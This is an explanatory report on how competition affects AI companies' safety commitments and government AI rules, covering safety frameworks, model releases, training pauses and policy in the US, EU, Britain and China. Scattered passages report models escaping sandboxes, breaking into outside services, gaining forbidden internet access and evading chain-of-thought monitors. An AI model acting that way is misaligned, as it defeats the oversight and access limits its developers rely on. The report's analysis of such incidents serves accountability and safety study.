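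A company can publish a safety framework that commits it to very little. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study by researchers at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so every company could have improved a great deal by adopting practices that others already used. Hardly any framework set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a level of ability at which development would stop. However, other industries can calculate risk limits from long accident records, which AI developers lack, so a precise figure published today might be only a guess.

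The broadest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including answers to a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven experts graded every company in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four did worse and only Meta did better.

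The institute has a stake in the debate because it campaigns for much stricter control of AI. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed that statement, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute, and another covers how companies engage with proposed safety laws. One of the seven experts also leads Encode, an advocacy group whose general counsel has publicly criticised OpenAI for not following its own framework. However, those two indicators belong to only one of the six areas, and the failing companies did badly in nearly all six.

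| Assessment | What it scores | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published proof of acting on the White House commitments | 16 | 83% | 13% |
| SaferAI | The content of safety frameworks | 12 | 35% | 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of safety practices | 9 | C+ | F |

OpenAI could score 83% in the study of the White House commitments and get a C in the index because a company can do most of what it promised and still, in the experts' opinion, do too little. DeepSeek failed the index, but it never signed the Seoul commitments and had no published framework to violate. Only the White House study tries to measure whether companies kept their commitments, and its evidence ends before the first serious tests of their frameworks.

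### When a model reached a threshold

Anthropic's promise to strengthen its safeguards was first tested in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof that the model needed them. The safeguards included real-time filters that check conversations for help with biological weapons, and more than 100 security measures, such as limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that store the model's weights. Anthropic kept its promise with rivals close behind, although it narrowed the security standard in the same month.

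In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Mythos, to selected organisations that could use it to repair software, a restriction it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the main operating systems and web browsers, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. Some runs cost less than $50, according to the Future of Life Institute. Fable, a version with more safeguards, followed in June. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

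A limited release costs less than a pause, and it spared Anthropic the blame that would have followed if criminals had used Mythos in the first weeks. But the company gave up sales to everyone else for about two months, while its rivals could sell whatever they had.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. Its framework treats a model as Critical for cyberattacks if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 6 August, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule this out for its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the finding the next day. The company paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, but let other work on the model continue. It also told the White House that it would delay Astra's release. Axios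 wrote that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risks.

Astra went on sale on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. By then, the evidence that it was dangerous had grown stronger. In expert tests, it had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had rated Critical, so its release depended entirely on better safeguards.

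OpenAI published some results for these safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other tests gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to break into surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

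The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed is slightly above 50%. That probably overstates the danger, because a jailbreak that fails once is likely to fail again, and OpenAI has other filters in addition to the model's own refusals. Its framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no minimum refusal rate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI set 91.5% as a target in advance or decided to accept it after seeing the result.

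OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was also less likely than Sol to reveal misconduct in its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors partly rely on. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that it took the trend seriously and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol. The company deserves credit for publishing the finding on the day of release, but the problem weakens one of the safeguards that justified the release.

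As far as the published record shows, OpenAI kept its promise not to release a Critical model without stronger protection. It is harder to say whether it followed another of the framework's rules, to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards, because some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet found the model to be Critical, or that it had already specified the safeguards, but it has not published when it specified them.

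### OpenAI's two pauses

Accidents led OpenAI to pause training in 2026, although concern about Astra also contributed to the first pause. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July also got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller-scale training, other research and product work continued during August. The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, until 28 August.

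The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access during a task that should have been offline. In its safety case for the training run, OpenAI had assumed this could not happen. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped the run, decided never to resume training that model, and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. This pause was broader than the one in the summer.

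OpenAI resumed training frontier models on 1 October and says the pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That figure counts from the day of the incident. According to an Associated Press story on KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, the company decided to halt development a few hours after its disclosure on Friday 25 September. If the wider halt began only then, it lasted about six days.

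During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

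OpenAI has given no figure for how much its two pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, slowed its progress. If capability doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, and the company made no progress during the pauses, it gave up roughly 14% growth in capability. The true loss was probably smaller because much of its work continued. By the same calculation, a developer that stopped for a year would give up nearly sevenfold growth. The pauses are good evidence that a company will accept a delay of weeks while its rivals continue, but they provide little evidence about whether it would accept a delay of a year.

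The Future of Life Institute observed in July that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all expressed support for a possible pause, but only if other companies paused too, and that none had committed to pausing first. OpenAI then went further than these public statements by stopping part of its work alone. Altman said this was in line with the company's commitment to intervene when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That commitment does not specify how long a pause should last or what should end it, so almost any pause would have satisfied it.

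By November OpenAI was describing pauses as a normal part of its work. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI also says the July incident convinced it that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain a capable model. It now monitors most uses of its frontier models, including every internal use that involves tools.

### Late, missing and disputed

Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on 25 March 2025. It had promised the White House that it would publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of its most powerful new models. It published the first such document for this model, known as a model card, about three weeks later, on 16 April, and a more detailed one on 28 April. Google told critics that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. But the public, whom such reports are meant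 to inform, was already using the model. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry.

A more serious dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI programming. It was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without some of the safeguards the framework requires at that level. These are safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their work. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to follow their own frameworks, so OpenAI could be fined if the allegation is correct.

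OpenAI denied breaking the law, arguing that the extra safeguards are necessary only when a model can also act independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The company said its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing long tasks alone. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

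The framework's text partly supports both sides. Its requirements for a model at this level include safeguards against misalignment during large-scale use inside the company, and they do not mention independence. Independence appears in the description of the risk those safeguards are meant to reduce. OpenAI's reading is possible, but its critics' is more natural, and OpenAI could have rewritten the rule before the release instead of explaining it in the model's safety report. However, OpenAI said in that report that it had no definitive evidence the model had reached the High level and was applying the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

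After the July incident, experts told Fortune (2026) that they doubted OpenAI had properly put the same safeguards in place. In August OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Protection was therefore incomplete in the area that critics had complained about five months earlier. This does not prove a violation, because the framework's rule applies to large-scale internal deployment, and a test may not count as deployment.

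In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, spread over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. People familiar with the team's work told reporters that the team had never received anything close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. Outsiders cannot confirm these reports without OpenAI's records. Developers also need computing power to keep up with their rivals, so keeping the promise would have left OpenAI with less of it for competing.

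### The record so far

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a consistent pattern in which commitments seem to give way when they conflict with releasing a model. The group looks specifically for violations and changes to policies, so its collection leaves out many promises that companies kept. A wider set of cases is more mixed:

| Commitment | What happened | Verdict |
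|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: strengthen safeguards against help with biological weapons | Did so in May 2025 without waiting for proof | Kept |
| OpenAI: protect a Critical model adequately before release | Delayed Astra and added safeguards | Kept, by its own assessment |
| Google: report publicly on the safety of major models | Published about three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly kept |
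| OpenAI: apply the safeguards for High cyber risk to GPT-5.3-Codex | Left out those against misalignment | Partly kept; OpenAI says fully kept |
| Anthropic: protect weights from sophisticated insiders | Narrowed the standard in the month it took effect | Rewritten before it applied |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards are not ready | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Rewritten before it applied |
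| Google DeepMind and Meta: pause at their own thresholds | Weakened their promises, according to the Future of Life Institute | Rewritten before it applied |
| Seoul signatories: publish a framework by February 2025 | Eight of 20 had not done so by the end of 2025 | Broken by those eight |
| xAI: finish its framework within three months | Took six months | Broken |
| OpenAI: give a fifth of its computing power to one safety problem | Dissolved the team after ten months | Broken, according to people familiar with its work |
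| OpenAI: halt work on a Critical model until it has specified safeguards | Continued some work on Astra | Cannot be checked |
| White House signatories: protect model weights | 11 of 16 published too little to earn a point | Cannot be checked |
| None that specifically required it | Anthropic restricted Mythos, and OpenAI paused training twice | Went beyond written promises |

A success rate calculated from this table would be misleading. The cases are here because they attracted attention, and some verdicts depend on whether a commitment is counted as one promise or several. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards, for example, are listed as one promise kept and another rewritten.

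### How much competition explains

Companies mostly kept promises that delayed them by weeks, and rewrote those that could have delayed them by months or years. Competition would produce this pattern, because a long delay gives rivals time to take customers and staff, but a company without rivals would also want to avoid losing a year of sales. Statements from people at the companies are stronger evidence that competition mattered, such as Kaplan's remark about competitors blazing ahead and Doshi's account of Google's release schedule.

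Competition is a poor explanation for companies' failure to keep the easiest commitments. A company can write a safety framework without delaying its models, and some of the signatories that published none, such as IBM, were not racing to build the most capable AI. They probably failed to publish because companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline. A company can also neglect a commitment because the wording sets no date, numerical target or penalty, even if the company's rivals are far behind.

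The companies that compete hardest at the frontier also tend to score best, the opposite of what one would expect if rivalry simply made companies less safe. The six highest scores in the study by Wang and colleagues went to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies are also rich and closely watched, and most signed the commitments early, any of which could explain their scores. The failing grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral would fit the formal models in which developers that have fallen behind take fewer precautions. But smaller companies also have fewer people to spare for safety work, and Meta received only a D+ despite its large resources.

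The restrictions on Mythos and the delay of Astra are evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that competition prevents any developer from being careful while others are not. Anthropic had shown what Mythos could do four months before OpenAI held Astra back, so OpenAI was not relying on a comfortable lead. But both cases involved cyberattacks, where a company can demonstrate the danger within days and would quickly be blamed for an attack. OpenAI had just had such an incident, and lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. These pressures may have outweighed competition for a while. Developers remain unsure about biological risks for much longer, and the promises that Anthropic rewrote include the most demanding ones about these risks, on protecting model weights from governments.

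None of these companies faced the same decision without rivals, so the nearest substitute would be to compare how long each developer tests and holds back its models when it is ahead and when it is behind. Researchers would need to know when the company finished training each model, discovered its dangerous abilities and judged its safeguards adequate, and what it believed about its rivals at the time. OpenAI published several of these dates for Astra. If every frontier developer did the same for every major model, researchers could begin to measure the effect of competition within a year or two.

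## How rivalry shapes the rules governments make

No law required AI companies to keep most of the promises they weakened or missed. A law could hold every developer in a country to the same standard, so that none would lose customers at home by being careful. But governments have rivals too, and an American law does not slow down a developer in China.

Competition affects rule-makers through fear of a rival state or of losing investment, and through lobbying by companies that know more about AI than officials do. Fear of a rival state can justify very large risks. In the formal models, competitors take fewer precautions when they think a rival's victory would be worse, and a government usually has more to fear from a hostile state than a company does from a competitor.

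How much a government fears losing investment depends on the size of its market. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who sells AI there, so a developer that moved its offices elsewhere would still have to comply unless it also gave up its European customers. Governments with smaller markets have less bargaining power.

Lobbying is harder to judge because a company's warning can be both self-serving and correct. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) points out that developers know the most about their systems and also have a commercial interest in the rules. If a company tells an official that a safety review would delay a model by months, the official may have no way to check the claim except by asking another company.

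### The order President Trump did not sign

In April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the head of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting. *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the two officials warned the banks about the model's ability to find security flaws. Federal agencies then spent weeks negotiating an executive order, which President Trump planned to sign on 21 May.

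According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the leaked draft was mostly about the government's own computers. It told agencies to strengthen their defences, hire security staff and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Developers could also ask the government whether a new model was capable enough to need special attention, and could give officials access to it for up to 90 days before release. Taking part was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out a licensing system.

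The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

The main opponent was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March. He telephoned the president that morning. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could make it compulsory (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). He also told Trump that companies were already cooperating, according to Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk helped persuade the White House. Musk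 denied it, writing on X that he did not know what was in the order and that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign.

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the order, and Bessent reportedly did too. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists wanted to go further and make testing and approval compulsory. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls, 79% wanted the government to test models before release.

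Two of the leading developers accepted the review, while the two executives said to have opposed it ran companies that were trying to catch up. A fixed delay may burden a company more if it is behind. The leaders may also have expected the review to hold back their competitors.

Officials had good evidence of the danger. Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, and tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. There was also some evidence about the burden of reviewing models. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the government would have had about six models under review at any time if each review took the full 90 days, or about two with a 30-day limit.

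There was much less evidence about China. No account of the calls includes an estimate of how much of the American lead a review would use up. A developer can keep training its next model while the government examines a finished one, so a review delays sales and access more than research. But at the rate METR estimated in January, the time horizon of leading models grows by about 17% in 30 days and 61% in 90, so a model that went through a long review would be noticeably dated when it reached customers.

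The agencies took more care in preparing the order than the president took in deciding to postpone it. They had negotiated with each other, briefed the companies and added a ban on licensing to answer the obvious objection. Sacks had attended briefings that week and reportedly said he would not oppose the review. One official said Sacks then called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody", which gave the order's drafters little chance to reply. The postponement was at least easy to reverse.

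China may not have been the main reason Trump rejected the order. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he might have rejected it even without a foreign rival, and competition with China was a more respectable reason to give.

### The order he did sign

Trump signed a very similar order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main change was that it shortened the voluntary review to at most 30 days (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). There had been no obvious change in the contest with China over those 12 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the shorter review as the AI industry's "latest victory". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order, although Anthropic and OpenAI had been willing to accept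 90 days.

Whether 30 days is enough depends on what the government does with them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the order does not mention testing. The order's only stated purpose for the 30 days is to decide whether it covers the model. A month may be plenty to test for cyberattack risks, since OpenAI needed only a few days of tests in August to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It would be too short for biology, where the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks.

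The shorter limit also has an advantage for developers' trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Under the draft, a developer would have shared its model with them only after the 90 days, so they could have waited three months for a tool that would help them find and repair their own flaws.

Critics on several sides thought the order gave officials too much discretion. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who worried that the government could use the order against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Adam Thierer, who defends permissionless innovation, called the order's voluntary nature a fiction. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration was redoing something it had hastily dismantled in its first year.

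### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5, the version of Mythos with more safeguards, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of the safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the government's response to that conversation.

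At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day, Anthropic received a call giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It did not comply at first. Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using the two models without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users that night.

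Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws that GPT-5.5 could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the response was far out of proportion. Officials replied that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

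The legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department relied partly on a rule against helping the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. In three earlier opinions, the department had told companies that using software remotely did not count as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) noted at the time that the government had not published the letter or its reasons.

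Rivalry between states can produce stricter rules as well as looser ones. Fear of China was a reason not to ask for a 90-day review in May, but three weeks later a model was withdrawn partly out of fear of what foreigners might do with it.

It was probably not the only motive. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. According to The Washington Post, officials also suspected that a South Korean company with access to Mythos had ties to China. SK Telecom, the company widely named in news reports, said the suspicion had no basis. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations lists several of these explanations and concludes that outsiders may never know which was decisive.

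The US government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days.

The suspension may also have damaged America's competitive position. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts 46 countries that are spending public money on about 135 AI projects of their own, and argues that the suspension gave them another reason not to depend on American companies. Dean Ball, who had advised the administration on AI, told Axios that the suspension showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind the government's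 own AI export programme (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

A quick, temporary ban can be a good decision when officials suspect a serious danger and do not have time to confirm it, and the government did reverse this one. But officials appear to have relied heavily on one company's report. Anthropic says it had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection. The ban also took the model away from security staff in allied countries, and the secrecy made it hard for anyone to point out a mistake.

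Ten days earlier, the order of 2 June had given agencies 60 days to build a better process for judging how dangerous a model's cyber abilities were. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise under pressure and go too far.

### A slowdown refused, then an accord

On 13 September, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea. According to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026), he attributed the warnings to unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that rushed legislation would lose the race to China.

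Sacks made a stronger objection. He wrote that the companies should slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He added that they had a selfish reason to be careful, because they could face enormous claims if their products enabled a major cyberattack. OpenAI's pause in August supports him, since the company didn't need anyone's permission, but it lasted only two weeks. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company that stopped for much longer would mostly help its rivals, which is why Amodei asked for common standards.

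Trump and Sacks also disagreed about what regulation would do. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* quotes Trump's prediction that strict rules would drive the leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks suspected Amodei of regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to get rules that protect established companies from newer ones. A badly designed rule could do either. Legislators should lighten a rule that is ruinous for everyone, but they could exempt small companies from one that mainly protects large companies.

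A government can refuse a slowdown after weighing it carefully, but the president announced his refusal before the White House meetings his economic adviser expected to hold that week. He called the danger "a hoax" two months after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. His remarks did not address that incident or the evidence that safety work was falling behind.

Even so, on 29 September Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks:

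- controls that monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from hacking into other systems
- a team inside the company that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently
- a committee of independent directors that oversees the results

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what auditors must test, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The companies agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In October Trump also created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The task force's reported charter proposes considering whether developers should be legally required to report security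 breaches and hacking incidents to the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim to" have its board committee review compliance.

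The accord sets dates, which makes it easier to check than the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. Early in January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. The quality of the audits will be much harder to judge. The companies will write their own internal standards, which are due a month after they hire their auditors. The auditors may also face the same conflict of interest as credit rating agencies.

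The accord took few resources and was easy to correct, and it drew on a method that banks and other industries already use. Its main weakness is that the people who would suffer from an accident had no obvious representative at the signing.

### Delays in Europe and Britain, and plans in China

The EU, Britain and China have all taken longer than planned over some of their rules for AI, for different reasons:

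| Government | Decision | Main stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Postpone duties for high-risk systems | Technical standards and national authorities were not ready | Delay in force since 27 July 2026; duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Britain | Put off a bill on the most powerful models | Ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright | No government bill before Parliament at the end of 2025 |
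| China | Prepare a comprehensive AI law | To improve governance and support AI's "sound development" | Still a plan in May 2026 |

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Large technology companies had lobbied for lighter rules, and the US government had raised concerns. The delay became law six days before the old deadline. The process took about eight months, compared with 40 for the original Act, although postponing a rule is much simpler than writing one.

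The stated reason was at least partly true, since the standards were late. The EU also took steps that are hard to explain by fear of losing investment alone. It kept the duties for general-purpose models, banned AI systems that make sexual images of children or intimate images of real people, and gave its AI Office stronger powers to investigate companies. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) therefore warns companies not to treat the change as a general pause.

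According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start usually falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The delay therefore gives companies 16 more months to start selling hiring software that may stay outside the rules indefinitely. Job applicants bear that risk, and they have far less influence in Brussels than the companies that asked for more time.

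Industry's supporters are not satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only gained time. If the rules are badly designed, delaying them until December 2027 will not fix them. The delay was a reasonable response to missing standards, but the EU will waste the extra months if the standards are late again. The duties will begin even then, because the EU chose fixed dates.

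Britain's delay fits better with a fear of losing investment. In July 2024, the Labour government announced that it would legislate for the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration, and that they worried about making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June they were planning a wider bill, covering both safety and copyright, for the following parliamentary session. Combining the two had a practical justification, but it tied a fairly narrow proposal to a much harder dispute between AI companies and artists. Meanwhile, the AI Security Institute still relied on developers' cooperation to test their models.

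China's plans matter to other governments because many of them cite China as the reason not to regulate. The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China* reports that the Chinese cabinet promised in May to speed up comprehensive AI legislation, and that the national legislature had AI on its agenda for the third year in a row. In April the government had also told AI companies to set up internal ethics committees. Chinese developers therefore do work under rules, although some American arguments imply otherwise. But the legislature has had AI on its agenda for three years without passing such a law, which suggests that Chinese legislators are hesitating too, and it is hard to tell from a plan how strictly officials would enforce the law.

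### The case for speed

The argument for staying ahead is strongest in cybersecurity. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of a hostile state in building models that can find unknown software flaws. Hospitals, banks and power companies then have six months to repair their software before the state can attack it with an equally good model. Waiting three months for a government review would use up half of that time, and waiting one month would use up a sixth. A state that falls behind may have to defend itself against attacks it cannot yet find or understand, and its domestic safety rules would not help it do so.

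Early rules can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. The EU set deadlines that depended on unfinished standards. California's computing threshold soon left out most of one leading developer's new models. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who has worked on AI policy in the Senate, told Binkley and O'Brien that testing the most capable models before release was reasonable but might greatly harm innovation. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought a 90-day review was worth its drawbacks, but accepted that reasonable people could disagree.

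These are good arguments for short reviews and for rules that legislators can easily change. They are much weaker against measures that take almost no time, such as reporting serious incidents, or against reviewing a model while trusted partners already use it to repair their systems.

Trump has also suggested that winning the race would itself help to deal with the risks. The formal models partly support this, because in them a competitor with a longer lead can take more precautions without falling behind. But a government that won't give up any of its lead to take those precautions gets no safety from being ahead.

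To decide how much of a lead to give up, officials would need to estimate how long the lead is, how much of it a rule would use up, and what harm the rule might prevent. They could get the length of the lead from intelligence agencies and estimate the rule's effect on it from developers' release records, then compare both estimates with what lobbyists tell them. The estimates would be rough, but officials could correct them as evidence came in.

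## How governments decide to adopt AI under pressure

Governments also buy and use AI. As buyers, they can insist on evidence without a new law, because they can refuse to pay for a model until it passes their tests. But an agency that wants the newest model before a rival gets it, or before a political deadline, has a reason to ask for less evidence.

A sound decision to adopt AI requires officials to define the need, test whether the system meets it, agree on terms with the supplier, make sure people can check the system's output, and monitor it in use. An agency can shorten each step without formally skipping it, for example by giving a human reviewer one minute per case.

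### The Pentagon's strategy

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, ordered its staff to treat military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that a model may do something its users did not intend.

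| Step | What a careful buyer does | What the January strategy orders |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Compares AI with the current method | Future funding depends mainly on how much staff use a system and its effect on missions |
| Testing | Tries the system on realistic work first | The newest models in use within 30 days of public release; testing and certification listed among possible "blockers" |
| Terms | Settles permitted uses, updates and exit | "Any lawful use" wording in every AI contract within 180 days |
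| Human review | Gives reviewers time and information to say no | Not mentioned |
| Monitoring | Records errors and corrects them | Monthly reports on speed; no required figures on errors |

A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can also waive any requirement that is not in a statute.

There is a reasonable argument for the strategy. At the rate METR estimated in January, a department that takes a year to approve a model will be using one with about a seventh of the leading model's time horizon. Feedback from soldiers within days may also reveal faults that a laboratory test would miss, but somebody has to collect those faults and pass them on. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2025 Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit of the Pentagon's programme for linking its forces' data. The auditors found no framework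 to guide the programme and little awareness of the lessons of earlier experiments.

The strategy also gives no estimate of either risk it compares, although it says the United States already leads its adversaries.

In May the department agreed with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. It had reason to want several suppliers. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, admitted that the department had depended on one AI vendor and could not easily switch.

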